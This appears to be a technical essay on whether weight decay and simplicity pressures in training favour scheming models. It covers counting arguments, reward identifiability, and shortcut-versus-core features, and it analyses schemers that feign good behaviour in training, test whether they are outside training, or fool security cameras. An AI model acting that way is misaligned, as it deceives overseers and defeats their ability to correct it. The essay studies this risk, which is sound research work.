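Wheaton also relies on training examples where the proxy and the intended objective require different behaviour. These would correct an openly misaligned model, but a schemer gets them right too, so they help only if the model sees them before it starts scheming. His argument therefore depends on the order of events in training, which wouldn't matter in Hubinger's scenario where training ends at the simplest solution regardless of the path taken.

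Wheaton's estimate of under 1% covers only hidden goals. It excludes models that optimise directly for reward and exploit flaws in the reward, so it isn't an estimate of how often training fails to produce the intended objective.

### Storing the objective or working it out again

Another argument compares the storage and time an honest system needs with what two kinds of schemer need, assuming all three plan equally well and have the same useful knowledge.

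| System | Extra things it stores | Extra work in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The training objective | None |
| Schemer that works out the objective | The simplest possible goal, and a rule for serving it by pretending | Deriving the objective, and planning for the world outside training |
| Schemer that stores the objective | The training objective, the simplest possible goal, and a test for being outside training | Running the test |

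The schemer that stores the objective is slightly more complex and slightly slower than the honest system, so a preference for simplicity, speed or any mixture of the two would disfavour it.

The schemer that works out the objective may store less but always takes longer. Suppose the training objective takes 300 bits to store, and the simplest goal and its rule take 50 together. The schemer saves 250 bits. If it takes 1,000 extra steps per episode, it has an advantage only when saving one bit is worth more than four steps. The argument's proponents expect storing a useful fact to be better than rederiving it every time, under most realistic trade-offs between bits and steps.

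Weight decay penalises only storage, not computation time. Designers limit time by fixing the number of layers and how many times the network runs per episode. They have some reason to keep the number of runs low, because with a fixed training budget, going from four runs per episode to five means training on a fifth fewer episodes. Hubinger expected designers to move away from favouring speed, and *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* explains that favouring it would reduce performance too much. An extreme preference for speed would produce a table of memorised answers. A moderate preference might avoid this, but it might also be too weak to rule out the schemer.

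A very capable planner might also need almost nothing extra to derive the objective, since it has to understand its situation anyway. Proponents respond that an honest system could do the same and stop storing the objective, and that "find out what they want and do it" is shorter than "I want paperclips, so I'll find out what they want and do it". This is Ngo's deletion again, and it is open to the same doubt, because a planner with the goal "I want paperclips" can derive the rest.

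None of this applies to a proxy that requires no pretence. For example, a system trained to guard a diamond might fool the security cameras whenever it can. It has no second goal to store and no extra step to run, so a preference for speed and simplicity doesn't protect against it.

### Counting functions and counting weights

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the argument that training would usually produce schemers because many goals could lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to behave well honestly. They point out that far more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, so the same reasoning would predict that networks almost always memorise, yet networks often generalise.

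Their example is four-digit addition, which has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \;\approx\; 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561},$$

and almost all of them are hopeless on the other problems. The network generalised anyway. Bad solutions weren't out of reach, either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data, and these were often close in weight space to the networks that ordinary training finds.

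This is strong evidence that training doesn't pick at random among functions that fit the training data. But the counting argument can still hold if we count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose a network has eight million bits of memory. If it stores the training answers in a table that takes up four million bits, there are $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ ways to fill the rest. If it uses a general rule that takes up 8,000 bits, there are $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$ ways. By this count, far more networks generalise than memorise.

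In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes applies this to goals. He argues that a specification that stops at "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and that the system then gets whatever happened to be in that part of memory as its goal. He concludes that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, and that neither predicts a failure to generalise. I think this answers the parody, though it depends on the system already being capable of scheming for whatever goal it ends up with.

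In Byrnes's picture, unused memory stays at random values, but weight decay shrinks any weight that has no effect on the loss towards zero. A schemer's goal does affect the loss, because without it the schemer would have no reason to behave well. Weight decay should therefore preserve just enough of a goal to motivate good behaviour. Whether that is a leftover goal or a pointer to the intended one depends on which has the lower norm.

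*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) traces the problem with counting arguments to the word "random", because the fraction of AI systems with bad goals depends on how one samples them. The same problem arises when one picks a random chord of a circle and compares it with the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint from anywhere in the circle.

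A critic objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any sampling method. The author answered that most DNA sequences that produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse might well give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepts that counting provides some evidence.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could now succeed. Such a sharp change can require a large weight norm. In the two-weight network, an output that moves by 1 when the input moves by 0.01 needs a slope of 100 and a squared norm of 200. But a capable network may already turn a subtle sign into a strong internal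 signal for other purposes, and then the change in behaviour could add little to the norm.

They also doubt that training would produce a general planner with a separate slot for its goal. Such a planner has to store information that is useless for its present goal because it might be useful for another. A network that learns habits suited to its training tasks doesn't need that information, so it might have a lower norm than an honest planner or a schemer, and it would have no separate goal for weight decay to erase.

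## The case that weight norm cannot rank goals

Representation cost is a property of functions from inputs to outputs. A goal, such as making paperclips or getting high reward, isn't such a function, so both sides so far may have been mistaken to compare the weight norms of goals. Whether they were depends on how the goals relate to behaviour.

### One function or two

Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are goals that lead to different behaviour on some levels of the coin game. *CoinRun* defines them as separate rewards, each giving 1 when the agent first achieves that goal. In the levels on which Langosco and colleagues trained their agent, reaching the coin earned both rewards at practically the same moment, but the rewards no longer coincide once the coin moves. *CoinRun* also describes an agent trained with a method called ACE, which let it go on learning in levels with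 moved coins but gave it no information about reward there. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. On levels with moved coins, the two agents compute different functions, which can require different weight norms, so a norm penalty can favour one of them.

Other pairs of goals lead to the same behaviour on every possible input. Suppose touching the coin is the only way to complete a level, and one person thinks the agent wants to touch the coin while another thinks it wants to complete the level. If the agent would act the same way under both goals on every screen it could see, the two goals describe a single function. The same weights compute that function under either description, so neither goal can have a lower norm than the other.

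Two networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms. In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 4 compute $4x$, and so do weights of 2 and 2. These pairs have different norms, but the function has a single minimum norm.

Larger networks also solve the same task in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, so that 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Some networks learn an algorithm called Clock and others learn a different one called Pizza, depending on their width and on how strongly they use attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a transformer. Networks often run several imperfect copies of Pizza at once. These results don't compare norms for a single function, because networks that give the same answers can produce different scores, and changing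 the width or attention changes the architecture. If the scores and architecture were the same, any difference in norm would come from the mechanism, and $R(f)$ would reflect only the mechanism with the lowest norm.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

A goal produces behaviour only together with some way of pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still knows only that

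$$p(R) = \pi.$$

This equation doesn't rule out any reward, because there is a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. When the coin agent runs past a coin, it may be planning well to reach the wall or planning badly to get the coin.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that this preference doesn't help. For an agent that always goes right, the following absurd explanations are all close to the shortest possible:

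- The agent has no preferences, and its planner goes right regardless.
- The agent values each step to the right for its own sake, and its planner takes whichever action pays most at that moment.
- The agent hates each step to the right, and its planner takes whichever action pays least.

The proof starts with any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward produces $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three explanations, so none of them needs a program much longer than the shortest one that fits. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so "wants the coin and pursues it competently" is about as simple as "wants to avoid the coin and always does the opposite of what it wants".

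How much "a few lines" adds depends on the programming language, and a rigged language could give the sensible explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones, but argue for this only informally. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the exact size of this bias and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A game-playing agent may have fewer such quirks, so its sensible explanation might be about as short as the absurd ones, but if they tied, we still couldn't pick it out by its simplicity.

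Penalising running time as well as length doesn't make a preference for simplicity work, and Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that other measures of complexity would fail in similar ways. They don't discuss weight norm, but it can be exactly equal for different goals. Suppose a network scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. The scores could be rewards, penalties that a perverse planner seeks out, or just part of how the network picks actions. All three descriptions fit the same weights, so weight norm can't rank them.

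The sign reversal also carries over to the network $y = uvx$, where $v$ can be read as the value the agent places on $x$ and $u$ as the planner's response to that value. The weights 2 and 2 describe an agent that likes $x$ and pursues it, while −2 and −2 describe one that dislikes $x$ but pursues it against its own wishes. Both pairs compute $4x$ with a squared norm of 8. A ReLU between the weights would break this particular symmetry by replacing the negative signal with zero.

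The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour and a preference for simplicity, so it leaves open whether a system such as a neural network has a goal inside it. The shortest program for an absurd explanation may contain a sensible planner and reward, run them, and then relabel the result. The proof does not rule out finding that planner and reward by reading the program.

### Different rewards, same best behaviour

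Suppose the observer knows that the agent plans perfectly. Its behaviour still doesn't fix its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to change a reward function without changing which policy is best. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for states that end the game. Then pay the agent for the change in potential whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

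$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and an agent can jump straight to a coin or climb onto a platform first and take the coin from there. Reaching the coin ends the game. The platform has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | New reward |
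|---|---|---|
| Start to coin | 1 | 1 |
| Start to platform | 0 | 9 |
| Platform to coin | 1 | −9 |

Under the original rewards, the direct route is worth 1 and the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under the new ones, the direct route is still worth 1 and the detour is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9. Each step spent waiting on the platform now brings 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Waiting forever therefore brings a discounted total of −10, which is worse than the −9 for taking the coin. The second agent is rewarded for stepping onto the platform and penalized for taking the coin from there, yet it goes straight for the coin like the first.

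If a network stored these rewards as three weights, they would add 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 to the squared norm in one case and 1 + 81 + 81 = 163 in the other. But the function from situations to best actions is the same in both cases, so its representation cost is the same, and a network may compute it without storing any rewards. Even the 2 can be lowered, because an agent that always takes the best action will behave the same way if all its rewards shrink tenfold, which reduces the 2 to 0.02.

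*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling, no other kind of change is guaranteed to keep the same actions best without assumptions about the environment. Many more changes do so once the environment is known. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One can assign any value to each state, then choose any rewards that make the originally best actions achieve exactly that value on average and all other actions achieve less. The reward for climbing the platform could be −1,000, for instance, and the direct route would still be best.

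Agents that sometimes choose worse actions reveal more about their rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that picks actions at random but favours better ones, with odds that depend on how much better they are. Shrinking all the rewards would change those odds and therefore the agent's behaviour, but adding a potential would not.

A potential doesn't have to be part of the reward. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is gives the same advantages. The number 10 on the platform could therefore be part of one agent's reward and part of another agent's initial estimates.

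### No separate norm for the goal

In the earlier made-up example, the intended function had a weight norm of 5,000 and "go right" had a weight norm of 4,800. Suppose an agent wants the coin but believes it is at the right-hand end, whatever the agent sees. This agent goes right on every level, so its function has a norm of 4,800. The function of an agent that wants the coin and looks for it has a norm of 5,000. Both agents have the same goal, and the difference of 200 comes from the belief.

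Subtracting the weight norm needed for beliefs and skill from the total doesn't give the weight norm needed for the goal, because the norms of a network's parts don't simply add up to the total. The simplicity argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's longer report, allows for something like this subtraction by comparing pointers to goals as well as goals themselves.

Ongie and Parhi prove that, if the norm excludes bias terms, the minimum norm needed to represent the sum of two functions is at most the sum of their minimum norms. They run the two networks side by side and add the outputs in the last layer. The combined network's norm is the sum of the two norms, and another network may compute the same function with a lower norm. For example, the minimum norms of $4x$ and $-3x$ in a two-layer network are 8 and 6, but their sum, $x$, has a minimum norm of only 2, so adding $-3x$ to $4x$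 lowers the minimum norm by 6.

Sharing weights has a similar effect when the outputs stay separate. For a two-layer linear network, the general formula that Jacot gives makes the cost twice the sum of the function's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along independent directions. Suppose the input $x$ indicates that a coin is nearby. One output reports the coin, which stands in for a belief, and the other moves the agent towards it, which stands in for a goal. Each output equals $x$. Separately, each costs 2. Together they have one singular value, $\sqrt{2}$, because a single hidden unit can serve both, and the total is

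$$2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83.$$

Adding the goal to a network that already has the belief therefore raises the weight norm by about 0.83, and so does adding the belief to a network that already has the goal. These two increases add up to 1.66, well below the full network's norm of 2.83. The norms for the belief alone and the goal alone add up to 4, which is too high, so any division of the 2.83 between belief and goal is a convention.

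The order of two goals can reverse from one network to another. Suppose a second input indicates a wall, independently of the coin. In a network that already reports coins, going for coins adds 0.83 and going for walls adds 2. In a network that already reports walls, going for coins adds 2 and going for walls adds 0.83. The cost of a pointer, defined earlier as $R_c - R_0$, is therefore well defined only when we specify both the goal and what the network already reports.

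### What weight decay can still favour

However, weight decay shrinks weights, which make up mechanisms. If two mechanisms could compute the agent's behaviour, the penalty favours the one with the smaller norm, even though the function is the same. Ngo's argument about deleting a schemer's hidden goal has this form because he compares two systems that behave identically in training, so $R(f)$ being a single number doesn't refute it.

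The comparison he needs is easy to write down. Let $R_m(f)$ be the smallest squared norm with which mechanism $m$ computes $f$. Then

$$R(f) = \min_m R_m(f),$$

and weight decay favours the mechanism with the smallest $R_m(f)$, though whether training reaches it is a separate question.

The mechanism also affects what a system will learn next. Suppose the two versions of the network for $4x$ each take one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, using a new example with input 1 and target 5. The weights 2 and 2 become 2.2 and 2.2, and the output rises to 4.84. The weights 1 and 4 become 1.4 and 4.1, and the output rises to 5.74. The networks computed the same function before this step and now compute different ones. Two agents with different motives but the same present behaviour might likewise diverge under further training, so the difference in their motives could matter for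 safety before it shows in their behaviour.

Using $R_m(f)$, though, requires deciding which weight settings count as the same mechanism, and the norm doesn't determine that. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines a Pizza network from the earlier work alongside a Clock network and finds that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders. The networks therefore use different mechanisms at the level of individual neurons but the same one at this more abstract level. If researchers can disagree about which weights count as the same mechanism for addition, they will find it harder to say which weights make up a goal such as making paperclips.

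Armstrong and Mindermann give an easier example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, either because she wants the money and her cards will probably win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and his confidence suggests that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but looking at her algorithm would show which one she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates them from his behaviour and calls if they are below half. This works only if the variable called "cards" represents cards, which is easy to check in a program with accurate labels and much harder in a brain or a neural network.

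Alice's two algorithms also use different information, so they would act differently in some other hand. That makes them different functions, and if reading cards takes smaller weights than reading Bob, a norm penalty would favour the Alice who wants money. Most goals that people worry about would also lead to different behaviour on some inputs. A schemer is dangerous because it would at some point do something that an aligned system wouldn't. On a set of inputs that includes that point, the two compute different functions, which can require different weight norms.

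That set of inputs may have to be large. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards with the same best policy in one environment can conflict completely in another. For example, suppose a lever moves the agent left or right with equal chance. One reward gives 1 for either result, and another gives 3 for right and −1 for left. Both average 1, so an agent with either reward will pull the lever if the alternative gives 0. If the lever is then changed so that it always moves the agent left, only the agent with the first reward should still pull it. For a trained network with fixed weights, the two goals become different functions only if its input contains some sign of how the lever now works.

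Comparing functions still doesn't give each goal a single weight norm, because many functions express the same goal. For example, a system that wants paperclips but believes nothing it does will help would do nothing, which takes a weight norm of zero. A fair comparison has to hold beliefs and skill fixed and change only the goal. The objection therefore succeeds against claims that one goal has a lower weight norm than another in general, but it doesn't show that weight decay is neutral between an aligned system and a misaligned one with the same abilities.

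The remaining questions concern functions and mechanisms, and can be studied with mathematics and experiments. Five of them bear on whether weight decay helps or hurts. The first is which of two features needs the smaller norm when both fit the training data. The second is whether deeper networks favour functions of low rank, which pass on few independent directions of variation, and whether the intended function is one of them. The third is whether a small norm implies a short description, as many arguments about simple goals assume. The fourth is what norms researchers have measured in fine-tuned language models. The fifth is whether ordinary training acts on differences in norm at all.

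## Which feature costs less when two features fit the data

Linear classifiers are the easiest place to start because their norms can be worked out by hand. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get its score. The core feature is the input property that determines the right answer, such as the shape of a bird. A shortcut feature, such as the water behind the bird, only correlates with the answer in training. A classifier that relies on the core feature represents the intended function, and one that relies on the shortcut a proxy.

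### Paying for the exceptions

Suppose the core feature is always +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The shortcut is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the class on all but $m$ training examples. Each example also has a private direction of length 10, a pattern that occurs in no other example, such as the graininess of one photograph. A weight along a private direction changes only that example's score, so the classifier can use it to memorise its class.

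As before, a fair comparison requires the same margin, here 1. The core feature achieves this alone with a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1. The shortcut has larger values and needs a weight of only 1/3, for a squared norm of 1/9. But this leaves each of the $m$ exceptions with a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its private direction. A weight of 0.2 supplies that and adds 0.04. In total, the shortcut costs

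$$\frac{1}{9} + 0.04\,m.$$

This is 0.991 for 22 exceptions and 1.031 for 23. The shortcut therefore has the lower weight norm for up to 22 exceptions, and the core feature does for 23 or more.

The true minimum mixes the two strategies. Suppose there are so many ordinary examples that memorising them costs too much. Let the shortcut supply a share $q$ of their margin and the core feature the other $1-q$. The exceptions then have a margin of $1-2q$ and need $2q$ from their private directions. Writing $K$ for the shortcut's total above, the squared norm is

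$$(1-q)^2 + Kq^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = 1/(1+K)$. With 22 exceptions, the core feature and the shortcut each supply about half of the margin, and the squared norm is 0.498, about half that of either pure strategy.

Going from 22 to 23 exceptions hardly changes the weights, but it changes the answers on new exceptions. The classifier has learned nothing about a new exception's private direction, so the margin there is $(1-q) - q$, which is negative when $K$ is below 1. The lowest-norm mixture therefore gets new exceptions wrong up to $m = 22$ and right from $m = 23$, exactly where the pure strategy with the lower norm also switches.

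Making the shortcut stronger barely moves this threshold. Even with an infinitely large shortcut, the shortcut solution would have the lower norm only up to 24 exceptions. Doubling the length of the private directions would raise the threshold from 22 to 88, because memorising each exception would add a quarter as much to the squared norm. If something similar holds for agents, the number of moved coins needed to stop "go right" from being the lower-norm policy would depend heavily on how much weight norm the network needs to memorise individual levels.

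### A core feature that is sometimes wrong

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this result for a noisy core feature. The feature's values follow a bell curve around +1 or −1 with a variance of at least 1, so it points to the wrong class in at least about 16% of examples. The shortcut has almost no noise, but it tracks an attribute that disagrees with the class in a small minority of examples. The private directions come from a large number of random inputs. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a weight along one of them hardly affects the other examples.

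A classifier that uses only the shortcut has to memorise the minority. A classifier that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example, in either group, where the noise leaves too small a margin. With $n$ examples, $n_{\min}$ of them in the minority, and private vectors of squared length $\sigma^2$, the bounds are

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

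where the $\gamma$s are positive constants. The first bound holds for one classifier that Sagawa and colleagues construct, and the second for every classifier that puts no weight on the shortcut. The full proof also covers classifiers that use both features.

The theorem requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to be in the majority and at least 100 examples to be in the minority, so the majority must contain at least 200,000. At that minimum size, the core classifier has to memorise roughly 32,000 examples and the shortcut classifier 100. The private vectors also mustn't be too long for the size of the dataset. Under these conditions, and with enough random inputs, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong on at least two-thirds of new examples in its worst group. A classifier without private directions for memorising examples can keep that error below a quarter.

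When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks, so even the most accurate classifier for the training distribution would use the shortcut. This advantage has nothing to do with weight norm, so isolating the norm's effect requires a core feature that always predicts the label correctly.

### A core feature that is always right

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study such tasks. Their running example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. They make the task as easy as they can:

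- The core feature determines the class, and its distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Within each class, the shortcut is independent of the core feature.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training.
- The input presents the two features separately.

The simplest dataset of this kind is the earlier example without private directions. It has only four distinct points, one for each combination of animal and background. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the background completely, however rare the exceptions are, because any weight on the shortcut reduces the margin of the exceptions, and only a larger weight on the core feature can restore it.

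For real images, unlike these four points, the smallest norm that gives every example a margin of 1 can grow with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found this when they trained linear classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using a random transformation of each image as the input. They assume this growth in their theory without explaining it, though they suspect it happens because larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

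The growth gives the shortcut an opening. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 without using the shortcut, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that do so for the exceptions alone. A classifier can use a shortcut of size $B$ for the majority and twice $w_{\min}$ for the exceptions. As long as $w_{\min}$ doesn't put any of the majority on the wrong side, the squared norm is

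$$\frac{1}{B^2} + 4\|w_{\min}\|^2,$$

compared with $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$ for the core feature. In the earlier example, memorising the exceptions alone would cost $0.01m$, so this formula gives the same $1/9 + 0.04m$.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. Suppose $w_{\min}$ has length 2, $w_{\text{all}}$ has length 20 and the shortcut has size 1. Using the shortcut then gives a squared norm of 17, and avoiding it gives 400. Their proof implies that the classifier with the smallest norm gives the shortcut a weight of at least 0.79. If the background changes on an example whose margin was 1, the margin falls to about −0.6 or lower, so the classifier gets it wrong. They also prove an upper bound on the shortcut's weight, which approaches zero as the two lengths become equal.

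*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves, without assuming that norms grow, that a model can favor the shortcut over the core feature. The core feature is ±1, the shortcut is $\pm B$, and the remaining inputs are random noise. Each example's noise serves as its private direction and has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the total number of inputs.

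The proof divides all classifiers into those that rely on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut, and those that rely more on the shortcut. In the first group, the squared norm is at least about $6.7k/d$ for $k$ exceptions. In the second, the proof constructs a classifier with a squared norm of about $4k/d + 1/B^2$, the same formula as before. If $B$ is large enough, this is below about $6k/d$, so the minimum-norm classifier must be in the second group. This result is stronger than a comparison between classifiers that each rely on only one of the two features, because the two groups also include every classifier that mixes them.

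The theorem requires the exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the $n$ examples, $B$ to exceed a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$, and $d$ to be at least $C_1 k\log(3n)$. The last condition is very demanding, because $C_1$ is over five million in the proof. Puli and colleagues emphasise that the shortcut can win even with fewer inputs than examples, but with this constant the proof covers that case only when there are over a hundred million examples, even for a single exception.

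Their experiment was much smaller. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs, $B = 10$ and about 100 exceptions. After 50,000 passes through the data, it fitted every training example but scored below 40% on new examples where the shortcut was usually wrong. The shortcut classifier from the proof would have a squared weight norm of about 1.34 here, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. A mixture of the two features with a lower norm might still rely on the shortcut, but the proof doesn't show this.

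Unfinished training is another possible explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues show that gradient descent can rely on a shortcut for a very long time even when the minimum-norm classifier ignores it. Their equations describe continuous gradient descent on an exponential loss. If both features in the four-point dataset have size 1 and the shortcut is right 90% of the time, then by these equations the shortcut's weight is 17% of the core feature's after a training time of 1,000, and still 8% after a million. Early in training, gradient descent puts weight on the shortcut because it correlates with the label. By the time the classifier is mostly right, the gradients are too small to remove that weight quickly.

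They found the same effect in neural networks by copying each majority example until the majority outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies can't change which classifier has the smallest norm, because they add no new constraints. Yet networks trained with the copies relied more on the shortcut than networks trained without them. Reliance on a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut has the lower norm.

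### Larger models and stronger penalties

Sagawa and colleagues also ran experiments on two image datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. They reweighted the training loss so that rare groups, such as blond men, counted as much as common ones. Then they varied model size and measured the error on the group where the model did worst.

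| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error | Worst-group error of models that fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6%, at the smallest width | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6%, with 90 random features | 42.4% at best |

The average error fell as the models grew, so only the rare groups were harmed. The larger models made no mistakes on the blond men in the training set but many on new ones, which suggests that they had memorised the training examples. The smaller models couldn't memorise enough examples to do this, and used patterns that also worked for the rare groups.

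This fits the norm account, but Sagawa and colleagues didn't compare the norms of core and shortcut solutions for these images. Their simulations come closer to testing it. Larger models no longer did worse on the rare groups when they replaced the shortcut with noise or made the groups equal in size. The two-feature example also predicts the result for equal groups. A weight on the shortcut then helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the lowest-norm classifier gives the shortcut no weight.

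Discarding data from the larger groups has the same effect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images to make the groups equal in size. A large model trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The smallest model, trained on all the images, had an average error of 11.3%.

Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger norm penalty substantially lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, though it raised their average error. They increased the penalty strength to 0.1, from 0.0001 on CelebA and from zero on Waterbirds. If the smallest-norm solution uses the shortcut, a stronger penalty might be expected to raise the worst-group error instead. Without reweighting, that error stayed high at every penalty strength they tried.

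This is probably because memorising every exception would have added more to the weight penalty than it removed from the training loss. Minimum-norm results apply when a model fits all its training data, and the strongly penalised models no longer did. When a model fits everything, reweighting doesn't change the maximum-margin solution. Once some loss remains on the exceptions, reweighting makes that loss count for much more. A weight on the core feature reduces the loss on all the exceptions at once, while a weight on a private direction reduces it for only one.

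In the two-feature example, 20 exceptions among 1,000 examples are few enough for the shortcut to win under a weak penalty. Under a very strong penalty, the weights stay close to zero, and with the logistic loss each weight is then proportional to how much increasing it raises the average margin.

| Relative weight under a very strong penalty | Core feature | Shortcut | Private direction of one exception |
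|---|---|---|---|
| Without reweighting | 1 | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| With reweighting | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The margin on a new exception is proportional to the core feature's weight minus three times the shortcut's weight, which is −7.64 without reweighting and 1 with it. The same strong penalty therefore leads to the proxy without reweighting and to the intended function with reweighting.

More recent theory extends the question to regression, where the model predicts a number. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, consider the roles of regularization, simplicity bias and overparameterization together. Even a regression with two features and unlimited data shows why regularization matters. Let the core feature be ±1 and the shortcut ±3, with the shortcut right 95% of the time, and minimise the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the squared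 norm. For a shortcut that agrees with the core feature, the contributions to the prediction are

$$\text{core: } \frac{1.71 + \lambda}{D}, \qquad \text{shortcut: } \frac{8.1\,\lambda}{D}, \qquad D = (1+\lambda)(9+\lambda) - 7.29.$$

Without a penalty, the core feature contributes 1 and the shortcut contributes nothing. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.24, the shortcut contributes more than the core feature, and the predictions for exceptions have the wrong sign. There are no private directions here, so memorising plays no part. The penalty causes the reliance on the shortcut because the shortcut is the larger feature and needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution. If the shortcut were right only half the time, as in data with equal groups, it would get no weight at any penalty strength.

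The training loss also affects which feature a model uses. Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer inputs than examples, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin uses only the core feature. The usual logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so they tried four losses that discourage overly large margins. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with the usual loss to between 75.9% and 80.5%, and all four losses also helped on CelebA and on a toxic-comment detection task. They trained all of these models with weight decay, which suggests that whether a model relies on a shortcut depends on which loss the weight penalty is combined with.

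They also found that tuning the learning rate and weight decay changed worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 percentage points under the usual loss. Of two configurations they compared closely, the better one had higher values of both, which they suggest made training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. Because the learning rate and weight decay changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from weight decay.

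### A larger feature or a simpler one

In all three proofs, the shortcut has the lower norm because it is larger, less noisy or easier to supplement with memorised exceptions, not because it is simpler to compute. In the first example, the classifier reads both features directly from its input as single numbers. If the designer divided the shortcut by ten before training, using it would require a squared norm of about 11 instead of 1/9, and the core feature would have the lower norm even if the shortcut needed no memorised exceptions.

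With human values, by contrast, the worry is that the intended function may be harder to compute than the proxy. Sagawa and colleagues note that an accurate classifier based on core features might need a high parameter norm, but they leave this possibility to future work. A linear classifier can't test this because it doesn't have to construct its features.

A deep network constructs its features, and it can also amplify a weak feature over several layers. Suppose a chain of $L$ weights multiplies a feature by $a$ in total. The squared norm of the chain is smallest when all the weights have the same size, and it then equals $L\,|a|^{2/L}$. If the shortcut has no exceptions in the data, the core feature of size 1 needs $a = 1$ and the shortcut of size 3 needs $a = 1/3$. With one layer, the core feature needs nine times the squared norm of the shortcut. With two layers it needs three times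 as much, and with ten only about 25% more. Depth therefore removes most of the advantage that a shortcut gets from its size alone.

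## How depth favours functions of low rank

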